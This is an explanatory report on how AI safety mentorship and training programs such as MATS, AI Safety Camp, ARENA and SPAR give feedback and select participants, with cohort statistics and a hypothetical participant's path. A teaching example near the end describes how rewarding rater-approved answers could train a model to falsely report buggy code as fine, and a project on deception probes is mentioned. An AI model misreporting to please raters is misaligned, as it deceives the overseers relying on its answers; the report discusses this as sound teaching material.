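# How AI safety mentorship and training programs give feedback on research ideas

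## The programs and the points at which they give feedback

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of human control. Newcomers often enter it through short training programs. Some programs teach technical skills in a classroom. In others, newcomers spend about three months on a research project, under an experienced researcher or in a small team. A large part of what both kinds of program offer is criticism of the newcomer's question, proposal or results, with suggestions for what to try next.

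Four such programs are MATS, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and SPAR. MATS used to call the people it trains scholars and now calls them fellows, and SPAR calls them mentees. This report uses "participant" for all of them. A mentor is an experienced researcher who advises participants on the content of their research.

### What each program offers

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a full-time research fellowship that pairs participants with mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the current cohort runs for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, in Berkeley and London. Applicants need no experience in AI safety. They first apply to one or more of seven tracks, which range from experiments on AI models to policy and biosecurity, and then to streams within a track. A stream is a mentor or team of mentors and the participants who work under them. Participants can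 expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows their progress and plans.

MATS has grown quickly. Its *Summer 2022* lists 31 participants and seven mentors for the first full-scale cohort. When it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021. It has since moved to three cohorts a year.

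AI Safety Camp is a part-time, online program in which a research lead (called a "project lead" on the camp's newer pages) proposes a project, chooses a team and guides its work. Leads need some research experience, and one year of a PhD or an earlier training program is enough. Teams usually have three to five people including the lead, as the camp recommends. For its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, the camp listed 27 public projects and expected every team member to work ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. The camp counted 405 applications for the 32 projects in its tenth edition.

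The person who criticizes a team member's work at AI Safety Camp may have only slightly more experience than the team member. Tristan Williams, a former research lead, wrote on the camp's fundraising page that he probably lacked the experience to lead a project in SPAR, and that the camp had judged him largely on his idea. The camp has few organizers, and they concentrate on the proposals. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants and two staff for the ninth edition.

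ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week taught course in the machine-learning skills that AI safety research uses. The eighth round ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, started with 27 participants and finished with 26. It selects participants by coding test and interview, and its staff do not regard it as an entry-level program. Of the 26 who finished, twelve held or were working toward a doctorate, and eight already had experience in AI safety. Participants write code in pairs and get most of their feedback from their partners and from teaching assistants, who help with exercises and answer questions.

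SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, like the camp, but has mentors, as MATS does. Its spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16 with more than 130 projects, which SPAR called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. For the previous round, in fall 2025, SPAR expected more than 200 participants on more than 80 projects. Undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals can apply, and SPAR requires no earlier research experience. Participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week on the program, and mentors spend 2 to 10. SPAR normally looks for mentors with about the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS participant.

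### Why beginners lack criticism

In July 2022, Adam Shimi founded Refine, a three-month incubator for new researchers, at the AI safety company Conjecture. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he listed three obstacles to getting more researchers to work on widely different approaches. One was the lack of feedback for people who start on their own. He wrote that the Alignment Forum, the field's main online venue, offered little comment even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. Feedback came mainly from other researchers, but "when you start you usually don't know anyone." Shimi thought that people in this position lose motivation and lose track of whether their work bears on the core problem.

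Shimi was explaining why his own program should exist, and he had in mind conceptual research, meaning work on how to frame the problem of making AI systems safe. Experimenters at least get some feedback when their code fails. The programs have also expanded greatly since 2022. Still, ARENA had 571 applicants for fewer than 30 places, and people rejected by every program are in roughly the same position as those Shimi described.

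Some participants also value the structure that programs provide. One participant told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than faster learning. Chris Leong, who led a project at AI Safety Camp, said the weekly meetings got him to do work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. Regular meetings can help a beginner even when the comments are ordinary, which makes the effect of the comments hard to isolate.

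### From a first question to a final talk

Suppose a software engineer named Ines wants to know whether a probe that works on one set of texts also works on another. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, for instance to detect deception. AI Safety Camp hosted a project on much the same question in 2026. This example follows Ines through all four programs, although few people attend them all.

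She starts at ARENA. In the week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, she trains a probe that does no better than chance. She asks a teaching assistant, who sees that she took the activations from an unsuitable layer of the model. The exchange takes a few minutes and nothing depends on it. At the end of the day she fills in a two-minute form, and ARENA puts her answers about her programming partner into an algorithm that looks for better pairings. Participants in the 2026 round wanted even more chances to ask questions, and their suggestions included bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and a clarifying session in the middle of the hardest days.

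Next Ines applies to a SPAR project, and the mentor's form asks how she would test her idea. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that applicants who describe an experiment explain why they would run it, what data they expect, how they would interpret the data and what the result would contribute to AI safety. Such an answer shows some of an applicant's research taste, meaning their judgment about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. Ines might propose ten new datasets when two well-chosen ones would answer her question. A mentor with good taste would notice this at once but might have trouble stating the rule she had broken. The programs still try to measure taste. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS gives applicants to its Empirical track one or two standardized assessments, which cover research taste and technical skill.

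The SPAR mentor then accepts or declines Ines. SPAR tells applicants that its own team does not make this choice. If the mentor declines her, she learns very little about her idea, because mentors often have more strong applicants than places and many want one specific skill. If the mentor accepts her, she works under the mentor for three months and writes the regular progress reports that SPAR requires.

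With that experience Ines proposes a project of her own to AI Safety Camp. Here she has to supply a theory of change, an account of the steps by which her research would reduce a risk. In the proposal template, AI Safety Camp asks how the project would help to reduce risk from advanced AI if it succeeded, and under what assumptions about AI and society that would hold. A real example comes from the eleventh edition, where one team wanted to build tools that let social scientists and other non-engineers run safety evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can or will do. The proposal on the site of AI Safety Camp runs through these steps:

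1. Easier tools bring in more kinds of experts.
2. Their participation makes the evaluations more mature.
3. Better evaluations lead to better safety decisions.
4. Better decisions lower the risk.

A critic can challenge specific steps of the argument when it is written out like this. For example, the third step fails if the companies that make the decisions do not act on evaluations.

People disagree about how hard the organizers should press on such arguments. Leong wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp should filter projects more, because requiring a strong theory of impact for every project would teach newcomers to think about impact. Linda Linsefors, then an organizer, replied that a theory of impact that makes sense was already one of the main criteria. Both can be right, since a theory can make sense under some plausible assumptions and still be weak. The organizers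 wrote on the same page that they may accept proposals they do not yet consider a priority if the research leads use feedback to refine them. For its twelfth edition, the camp intends to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously at the application stage, which partly addresses Leong's suggestion.

Ines sends in her draft, and an organizer writes in the margin, "Who would use this probe, and what would they do differently if it worked?" How much this comment helps her depends on when she gets it. For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp set deadlines of September 28, 2025 for first drafts and October 19 for refined proposals. Between those dates, the organizers commented on the documents and held at least one call with everyone who had applied on time. They judged only the refined version. On October 5, the comment is therefore developmental feedback, which is meant to improve the work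 and does not determine a decision. Ines can respond by naming a user or changing the project. If the organizers write the same sentence on October 20 as their reason for declining the proposal, it is evaluative feedback, a judgment used to make a decision, and she cannot act on it until the next edition.

At Refine, Shimi wanted to keep these two uses of criticism in separate periods. He planned to evaluate when he selected people and when he reviewed the program afterwards, and to think only about how to help during the program itself. He wrote that constant judgment is corrosive, but admitted in the same text that he also had to run Conjecture's selection and final evaluation and had no perfect solution. The camp's two deadlines formally create a similar separation, but the organizers who make suggestions in early October belong to the same small staff that decides later that month, so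 an applicant could easily mistake a suggestion for a condition.

The separation is harder to keep at MATS, where Ines goes last. She meets her mentor every week to present her findings and leaves with things to try. The amount of feedback she gets depends on the stream she joins. Among the streams that MATS describes for autumn 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, offers at least an hour a week and often two or three. One biosecurity mentor plans two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code. In the Anthropic stream, each project has a primary mentor who is both the default person to ask for feedback and the main decision-maker on the project's milestones, so participants bring half-formed doubts to the person who will decide whether the project has reached its goal.

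Midway through the program, Ines submits a graded research plan that describes the threat she is concerned with, her theory of change and the work she plans to do. At the end, she presents her results at a symposium. SPAR holds a similar event online, called Demo Day, which researchers from other AI safety organizations attend. Last year SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes there. Questions after a talk may still improve the paper, but they come too late to change the project much.

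Ines may also want an extension, a further funded period of six to twelve months in which selected participants continue their projects. MATS reserves extensions for people who show strong research potential during the main program. In recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80 percent of applicants, which suggests good odds for those who apply, though the figure leaves out participants who never applied, perhaps because someone had advised them against it. Participants show their potential partly in the weekly meetings, so even a mentor who only wants to help forms impressions there that may count later.

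The table lists the main occasions for feedback in each program and what follows from them.

| Program | Who gives feedback | Occasion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Teaching assistants and programming partners | Exercises during the day | Participant corrects the exercise |
| SPAR | Mentor | Application to a project | Place on the project, or rejection |
| SPAR | Mentor | Supervision during the three months | Changes to the work |
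| AI Safety Camp | Organizers and earlier research leads | Draft proposal | Research lead revises before the judgment |
| AI Safety Camp | Organizers | Refined proposal | Camp hosts or declines the project |
| AI Safety Camp | Research lead and team | Weekly meeting | Changes to the work |
| MATS | Mentor | Weekly meeting | Changes to the work, and an impression of the participant |
| MATS | Graders | Research plan, midway | A grade |
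| MATS | Audience at the symposium | Final talk | Suggestions for the paper or later work |

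## Answering beginners' questions in courses

Some beginners keep their questions to themselves, so teaching assistants can't answer them. In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran an online course on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In a survey afterward, about 83 percent of respondents said they had felt comfortable contributing to the weekly discussions, about 11 percent said "kind of", and about 2 percent said they had not. Their reasons for holding back included knowing less than their peers, feeling more junior, having no strong opinion on the week's topic and struggling with the language. Only 83 of the 168 participants answered the survey, and people who felt out of place were probably less likely to answer, so the share who stayed quiet may well have been larger.

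Most of these reasons involve the other people in the room. A course can let participants ask questions in front of fewer people or group them with others at their level. ARENA relies mainly on small audiences.

### A day at ARENA

Each day of the ARENA course starts with a lecture, and then participants spend most of their time on coding exercises. In *ARENA 2.0*, a review of the 2023 round, O'Rourke and McDougall explained that the course emphasizes exercises so that participants know how to use the skills and don't just read about them. Participants can also answer many basic questions themselves by doing the exercises. For example, a participant who is unsure whether she has understood a formula can code it, run it and see whether the result makes sense.

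ARENA participants can also ask the partner working beside them. One participant in the spring 2025 round told ARENA that partners were "always super helpful" when there were gaps in their understanding, for example of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Admitting such a gap to one person who is stuck on the same exercise is easier than raising a hand in a lecture.

If neither partner knows the answer, the pair can call a teaching assistant through Slack, a workplace chat program. Several participants in the summer 2026 round told ARENA that the teaching, including being able to call for help this way, was one of the best things about the course. One wrote that a particular assistant always came running. Participants also praised the assistants for admitting what they didn't understand, which probably makes it easier for beginners to do the same.

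A participant in the January and February 2026 round told ARENA that the staff were patient and explained things multiple times. Another liked that lecturers kept to the core material and didn't follow every specific question into its details. A participant in the autumn 2025 round told ARENA that sometimes all the assistants did was "rubber ducking". Programmers use this term for explaining a problem aloud to a listener, traditionally a rubber duck, and noticing the mistake while talking. This suits embarrassing questions because the participant finds the answer herself and the assistant doesn't have to correct her.

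ARENA's daily form also has space for concerns and requests. A participant in the 2026 summer round said that eating with different people "decreases the threshold for getting help or opinions from others".

All this takes a lot of staff. ARENA named four teaching assistants, including the head assistant, for the 26 people who finished that round. With all four present, each would have had about three pairs to look after, but they worked in rotation, so each probably had more on many days.

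### What ARENA's participants valued and wanted changed

ARENA surveys participants on the last day of each round and publishes the average scores out of ten. The teaching assistant counts below include the head assistant and everyone who rotated through.

| Round | Dates | Participants | Teaching assistants | Teaching | Exercises | Overall enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 5 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
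| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 5 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 6 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 4 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

The teaching scores are high and close together. When the score fell from 9.3 to 8.7, ARENA noted that the staff were largely the same and suggested that participants had different tastes. Some wanted to learn by doing, some wanted the lecture at a different point, and some wanted no lectures. With fewer than 30 people in each round, a few such differences could easily move the average by half a point. Participants may also have scored generously because they were grateful for five weeks of free teaching, so their specific complaints are more useful to an organizer than the averages.

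In the summer 2026 round, about ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast, especially on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A similar number praised the lectures. Participants suggested longer lectures with less time for pair programming, a short outline the evening before, or reading the material first and meeting later for questions. I expect the last option would help shy participants most, since they could work out their questions in private after reading. Anyone who gets lost in a fast lecture is also still confused when the exercises start. In the interpretability week, some participants said they got through only about half of the planned material.

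Participants' complaints about the week on evaluations are more relevant to research. They said it gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, and how to think about baselines and statistical significance. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, so beginners need someone with good judgment to look at their work.

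Participants estimated that they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, and the reinforcement learning material in 3.3 weeks. ARENA took this as a sign that people could have learned much of the evaluations material by themselves. That may be right, but people who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one may also underestimate how long it takes to learn the difference.

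Sometimes beginners are confused because an exercise is flawed. In 2023, participants gave the material on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, a median of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training large models. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was largely because fewer people had tested the later chapters. Teaching assistants who record recurring questions can find such chapters early and tell the next person who asks that others found the exercise confusing too.

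### Saturday courses with fewer staff

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught part of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays, since few people can leave work and family for five weeks. It ran 14 sessions in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, each from 9:30 to 5:00. Each session began with an hour's lecture and covered roughly one day of ARENA's material. The organizers hired one teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, who worked remotely for both cities. They chose 21 participants from 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished.

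The course cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant. Free venues and volunteer organizers kept the cost down, and the organizers expect future rounds to cost more. They also asked each participant for a 150-dollar deposit and paid back 165 dollars to everyone who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The deposit may explain part of the completion rate. Studying with others may also have helped, since the participants who finished put their chance of completing the curriculum alone at 42 percent on average.

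TARA gave everyone a new partner each week. The organizers expected the mix of experience levels to help people learn and the rotation to widen their networks. But participants were not always fully engaged in their pairs, and some felt that the difference in skill held them back. ARENA has this problem too, and pair programming divided opinion more than any other part of its latest round. Unlike TARA, though, ARENA admits people by coding test and interview and uses their daily answers to find better pairs. TARA's organizers are now considering a coding test and interviews for future rounds. The test would narrow the range of skill levels, but it would also exclude some of the beginners who have the fewest other places to ask questions.

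TARA had one assistant for 21 people, so it needed a way to find confusion that nobody reported. Every week it asked participants how sure they were that they could teach the week's main ideas to a newcomer. About 90 percent of participants filled in a typical weekly survey. Their answers showed that they had the most trouble with week 8, which covered a small model trained to play the board game Othello. I like this question because a participant can admit confusion without identifying what she doesn't understand. But the answers come a week late, so they help the next group more than the current one.

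AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free course on 14 Saturdays from November 2026 to March 2027, has an instructor available and takes at most 12 people per session. Participants can start at any time and work through the sections of ARENA's material that matter most for their own goals. They don't have to keep up with a common lecture, but they may be working on different problems and so be less able to help each other.

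Some people work through the course material without staff. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026), a software engineer, rates the experience 9 out of 10 but complains that studying alone can get isolating. Zhang had begun studying interpretability with an AI tutor, which spares beginners the embarrassment of asking a person.

### Facilitated reading groups

Coding exercises are poorly suited to questions such as whether advanced AI is dangerous. Courses on such topics usually use reading groups, where a few people read the same texts and a facilitator guides the discussion. ARENA also tried reading groups, but in 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall judged them less organized than they had wanted and planned to tie each week's readings to that week's exercises.

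The EA Cambridge course had 28 facilitators for its 168 participants. Each week, participants read for about two hours and then met online for an hour and a half in groups of about five. The organizers ranked participants and facilitators by their estimate of each person's knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career stage. They then grouped people who were close together in the ranking.

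Facilitators had a guide with discussion prompts, and the organizers offered them a one-hour workshop in which they practiced handling a difficult discussion by role-play. Experience varied widely, and some had never facilitated before. Several of their methods make it easier to ask a basic question:

- Participants spend the first ten minutes reading the prompts and writing their own, then vote for the ones they want to discuss.
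- The group keeps a shared document for questions and comments.
- One participant summarizes the week's readings and chairs the discussion.

Voting helps because a beginner who sees four votes for "What is a mesa-optimizer?" learns that others don't know either. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the goal its designers had in mind. After the course's seven weeks of friendly discussion, participants often said they were still confused about this term. They also named inner and outer alignment, the two halves of the problem of getting a model to pursue the right goal.

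Respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10 and the discussions 7.8, but the written exercises only 5.7. Many skipped the exercises because facilitators didn't ask about them. Some groups thrived, while a few "seemed to whittle away to nothing". In response, EA Cambridge planned to vet and train facilitators better, match people more closely, and move people out of badly matched groups sooner. It also wanted facilitators to meet each participant alone before or during the first week. Participants can use that meeting to say what they don't know before they have to say it in front of four others.

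### Why MATS planned to make its discussions optional

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS held weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy. The seven topics included how hard it is to align AI with human aims, what AI companies are doing and which government measures would reduce risks from AI. MATS alumni and other members of the field led the groups, which lasted an hour to an hour and a half. MATS expected participants to attend unless they opted out.

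The median participant came to four of the seven group sessions. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 51 percent would have preferred fewer sessions and another 5.7 percent many fewer. One participant who got negative value from the groups found them "a bit basic" for people who already read LessWrong, a forum with a lot of writing on AI safety. Another wanted more technical readings that people may not work through without the extra motivation. Many wanted stronger facilitation.

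Time was also a problem. One participant said that the groups, including the reading, took about half a day, which became much harder to spare as research deadlines approached, and would have scheduled more of them at the start. Participants were doing full-time research, and MATS had told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew as much as someone who had completed an introductory course on alignment. But MATS assigned people to the groups at random, which helped one participant meet more colleagues than they otherwise would have.

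Rocket and colleagues decided to keep the groups but change the readings, format and timing, and to let people opt in so that the groups wouldn't take up the time of participants who were unlikely to benefit. This seems right to me for a program whose participants mostly know the basics, but it puts the few who don't at a disadvantage. When everyone attends, a participant with large gaps can fill them without anyone noticing, but signing up for an optional introductory session shows others that she needs it. A program could reduce this problem by advertising the session as preparation for a specific task, such as writing the theory of change in the research plan.

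EA Cambridge, TARA and MATS all had some trouble when people of different levels worked together, and the EA Cambridge facilitators who answered a survey generally thought that matching expertise was important. None of the three programs ran mixed and matched groups side by side, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Some people also benefit from mixing, such as the ARENA participant who relied on more knowledgeable partners to cover gaps in PyTorch. A sensible compromise is to match people by level for discussions, where a beginner may fall silent, and to allow a moderate difference between programming partners, who have to talk to get the work done.

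### Public places for basic questions

People who aren't taking a course can ask questions in public. In 2022 and 2023, LessWrong hosted a series of threads for any question about AGI safety, especially basic ones. The organizers told people that they needed no background and didn't have to search for an answer first, and asked those who replied to be kind. Rob Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, started aisafety.info, where volunteers write answers to common questions. A reader can look up an embarrassing question there without asking anyone. But the volunteers can't find out which part of the question each reader is stuck on, which is often the first step in a good reply.

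### Answering "just train it to be honest"

Suppose Ines is in the reinforcement learning week at ARENA and has just coded a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. She asks a teaching assistant, "If we're worried about AI deceiving us, why don't we just train it to be honest?"

A bad reply would be, "People have been over this for years. It fails because of outer alignment. I'll send you a post about it." The assistant may be right on every point, but Ines learns only that her question is old and that the problem is called outer alignment. She doesn't learn why the idea fails, and she probably won't ask another question.

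A better reply starts by asking, "What exactly would you reward?" Ines says she would reward answers that the raters mark as true. This matters because "train it to be honest" is too vague to be right or wrong, while a rule for giving rewards can fail in a specific way. Participants in the EA Cambridge course similarly suggested that discussions should push people to form explicit views and work out the reasons behind them.

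The assistant then asks Ines to imagine that a rater has read some code and believes it works, but the model has found a bug the rater missed. It asks what rating the model would get for reporting the bug. Ines sees that the rater will probably mark the true answer as false, and that training will then teach the model to say the code is fine. She has found the objection herself and can now apply it to other proposals. The post the assistant mentioned earlier would at best have given her the same objection, and only if she had read it.

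The assistant only now introduces the term "outer alignment", which is the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what the designers want. Here, the designers want true answers but reward answers that raters believe. Ines can connect the term to this example and use it to search for more.

The assistant also says which part of Ines's idea is sound. Rewarding true answers is reasonable where someone can check them, so the hard part is getting a reliable signal where nobody can check them. If the assistant doesn't know how to do that, it is better to say so. Ines then leaves knowing that her question led to an open research problem.

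Finally, the assistant suggests an experiment Ines can run that afternoon. She can change the reward in her own code to favor a false answer on one type of question, train the model again and check its answers. This lets her test the argument herself, and a surprising result would give her a better question for the next day. She might also return to the probe from the interpretability week, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of the final answer. But somebody still has to label the probe's training examples, and she can now ask what happens when those labels are wrong.

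## Reviewing applications and project proposals

People who review applications usually comment once, if at all, whereas teaching assistants can answer follow-up questions from a beginner who is still confused. Reviewers may also have several hundred other applications to read before the same deadline. AI Safety Camp can comment on every proposal because it receives a few dozen. MATS now receives more than two thousand applications for a single cohort.

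### What AI Safety Camp asks for

Everyone who wants to lead a project at AI Safety Camp fills in the same template, once for each idea. The camp asks research leads to write for potential team members, because it publishes the final version of each accepted proposal and people use it to choose a project. The document starts with a summary of 50 to 200 words. The longest part, "The non-summary", covers the project's theory of change, steps and limits. The camp suggests that leads describe the first step, what could go wrong and how they would respond, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project.

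Leads then describe what they will have produced by the end and how they will share it. They also describe any way the project could make the world worse, for example by spreading dangerous information or making AI systems more capable. The camp does not count ordinary failure as downside risk. The risk that a step will be harder than expected belongs in the project plan, and a project has no downside risk if its worst realistic result is that nothing happens. The last part covers the team size, the hours the lead will commit, and the skills the project needs, including any the lead lacks.

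Many of these prompts help a lead find weak spots before a reviewer does. Suppose Ines, the engineer from the earlier examples, wants her team to test probes for deception on five models and ten sets of texts. When she describes the least ambitious version, she writes "one model, two sets of texts" and notices that this would already answer her question. Under the backup plan heading, she writes that the team will try another kind of probe if the first one fails on new texts. The organizer then doesn't have to ask whether she has a backup plan, and can instead point out that such a failure might be the project's most useful result and ask how the team would rule out a bug.

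### From an unfinished draft to a decision

The camp lets leads submit unfinished proposals and offers to help improve them if the leads apply in time. It recommends letting anyone with the link comment on the document, so that the organizers can share the draft with trusted advisors. Leads who want more control can give access to the organizers alone. Open commenting lets later reviewers see earlier comments and avoid repeating them. But leads then receive criticism of half-formed ideas in front of several people, including some they have never met, and some beginners will find that hard.

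AI Safety Camp sets aside time for comments between the draft and the refined proposal. In its call for the tenth edition, it allowed four weeks, until October 20, 2024, and planned to post the accepted proposals five days later. The organizer whose ideas best matched a proposal would work on it with the lead, mainly through comments in the document. Earlier research leads and up to a handful of other trusted people would also comment.

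An organizer with similar ideas will understand a proposal quickly but may have the same blind spots as the lead, so outside comments are worth arranging. AI Safety Camp guaranteed only one call with each lead who applied on time. Any further help depended on how many people applied, so two or three people could keep the promise even in a busy year. For its eleventh edition, the camp accepted at most two proposals from each person, after previously setting no limit. A person can lead only one project, so every extra proposal takes up reviewers' time on a plan that its author may never carry out.

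The organizers judge whether the revised version's theory of change explains how success would make the world safer, and whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months. If a plan is too ambitious, they suggest picking a smaller goal within it. They turn down any project they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. They also ask whether the lead has the skills, time and commitment to complete the project, since the camp recruits a team for the lead.

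Proposals that meet this standard do not compete with each other. Linsefors, the organizer who replied to Leong, explained on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp accepts every project above a minimum and is strictest about possible harm. This makes honest criticism easier to give, because an organizer can help one lead fix a plan without hurting another lead's chances. Any objection that the lead can fix is worth stating. When a mentor has to rank 40 people for two places, however, helping one applicant can reduce another's chances.

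The drawback is that weak projects get in. Linsefors accepted that a reader might think most of the listed projects were poor, but she expected readers to disagree about which were good. She also argued that people learn more on a mediocre project than on their own. That is plausible for the team members, most of whom have few other opportunities, but it doesn't address the concerns of a donor who cares mainly about the research.

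### How many proposals two people can review

AI Safety Camp opened 29 projects to team members for its ninth edition, after rejecting a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the others. About four of the accepted projects were for restricting AI development, so the camp probably received around six such proposals and 31 others, or 37 in total. This is a rough estimate because the camp gave rounded fractions.

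The 405 applications mentioned earlier for the tenth edition came from people who wanted to join a team, and the research leads read those. Staff used to read them, but they found it the most time-consuming part of running the camp and often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that required specific skills. The leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with, so the camp now helps them prepare their own questions and interviews.

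After the ninth edition, which only two staff ran, AI Safety Camp described individual feedback on all proposals as very staff-intensive and "the biggest bottleneck in our system", and asked for volunteers who could review proposals in particular research areas. If each of the 37 proposals took three hours, including the comments, the call and a second reading, the total would be 111 hours, or about 14 hours a week for each of the two organizers over four weeks. That was manageable, but they were working as volunteers that year and also had a camp to prepare. They admitted settling for good enough, and listed too little selectivity among the ways the camp could fail. With funding, they wanted to spend more time questioning leads about the assumptions their plans depended on.

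The camp's later budgets give a more practical estimate. The camp would commit to 25 projects with two paid organizers, or 35 with a third who would help evaluate technical proposals. A program copying the format could therefore start from about a dozen projects per organizer.

### A promise of feedback to 300 applicants

The organizers of one online program wanted participants to spend up to five weeks on what they saw as the hard part of alignment. They promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and 298 people signed up. The program started two weeks late and was somewhat disorganized at first, and about 15 people took part.

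The founder had planned to hand the reviewing to more technical members of the team, but concluded that nobody else on the team met all the requirements at the time. Besides technical knowledge, a reviewer needed to know what alignment research requires, communicate well, have several hours free every day, and be interested enough to go through the applications. A teammate had also built reviewing software that was meant to rank applicants with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that turns many comparisons between pairs into one ranking. Fixing and adjusting the software took several days, and the founder found it faster to review by hand.

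The founder could have foreseen the problem with a short calculation. At an assumed 30 minutes each, 298 applications take 149 hours, which is almost four weeks of full-time work for one person, or 37 days at four hours a day. The founder and the team were also writing research guides for each track, which required much more reading and mathematics than they had expected and also delayed the start. The feedback was therefore only one cause of the low turnout, and some people who sign up for an online program will always fail to show up. Still, the promise of feedback occupied the founder in the weeks before the program opened, when the program most needed the founder for other work.

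One reader replied to the founder's account that it would have been better to start on time without the feedback, or to send it a month after the program ended. The founder has since planned to announce the program at least three months ahead and to promise comments only to the first 50 applicants. The others would get prepared lines giving the general reason for the decision, such as too little mathematics with no background in software engineering, neuroscience or philosophy to make up for it. At the same assumed half hour each, comments for 50 people take 25 hours. If choosing a prepared line takes three minutes, the other 248 applications take about 12 hours more, so the whole job takes about a quarter of the original time. But the first 50 people to apply aren't necessarily the ones who would gain most from comments, and a program could just as easily give the 50 places to people who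 ask for them.

### Selection at MATS

MATS had 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 cohort and accepted 15 percent of them. Mentors chose their own participants, mostly using demanding questions and tasks, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 percent to 33 percent.

Rocket and colleagues defended the difficult application process by arguing that a few participants account for most of the program's impact and that mentors have little time. They would rather turn down a strong applicant than admit a weak one. This policy may be right for the mentors, but it makes a rejection from MATS weak evidence about the applicant.

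MATS paid a testing company, CodeSignal, to check applicants' general programming ability. The budget covered only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who would take the test. Of the people MATS accepted, 40 percent had a perfect score, compared with 15 percent of applicants. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and later told MATS they wished their applicants had more programming experience. MATS planned to use the test more widely.

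Competition has become much stiffer since then. By 2025 MATS was telling prospective applicants that it selected about 4 to 7 percent of them. Unsigned analyses of MATS's application records, written in May 2026 to help plan the next round, give more detail. One of them, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, reports 1,184 completed applications for the summer 2024 cohort, then 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the next three, and 2,210 for summer 2026. The counts in these analyses are more reliable than the commentary. For example, a remark on the same page is that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table beside it shows that share falling from 44 to 35 percent.

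Summer 2026 was also the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before the streams saw them. The figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which excludes seven duplicate applications.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
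| Got at least a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came after the first screen, when a language model scored each application against a rubric. For the Empirical track, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS reduced the research score by 15 percent if the applicant's experience was only adjacent to the topics of the streams she wanted, and by 40 percent if it was distant. Someone with equal scores in all three areas but distant experience therefore lost a fifth of her total. Ines, who has spent years writing software and a few weeks on probes, might well be cut at this stage. About 1,400 people left before the streams reviewed anyone, and for most of them there was probably no mentor's opinion of their ideas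 to pass on. Applicants may not use language models to write their answers unless a form allows it.

In the overview of the same analyses, MATS (2026) reported that scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings, perhaps partly because most of them had high scores, which left little variation to compare. Everything in the applications together explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS therefore recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it, the opposite of what it had planned two years earlier.

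### Neel Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, has long used his own process to choose his MATS participants. He lets about 30 people start and decides who can stay after seeing them do research.

In the winter 2023–24 round, Nanda admitted 30 people to a month-long online training phase, and 10 went on to the main program. The trainees spent three weeks watching him do research live, reading papers in groups and solving problems together. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, which was the main basis for his choice of whom to accept. The pairs he accepted kept working on their sprint projects in Berkeley.

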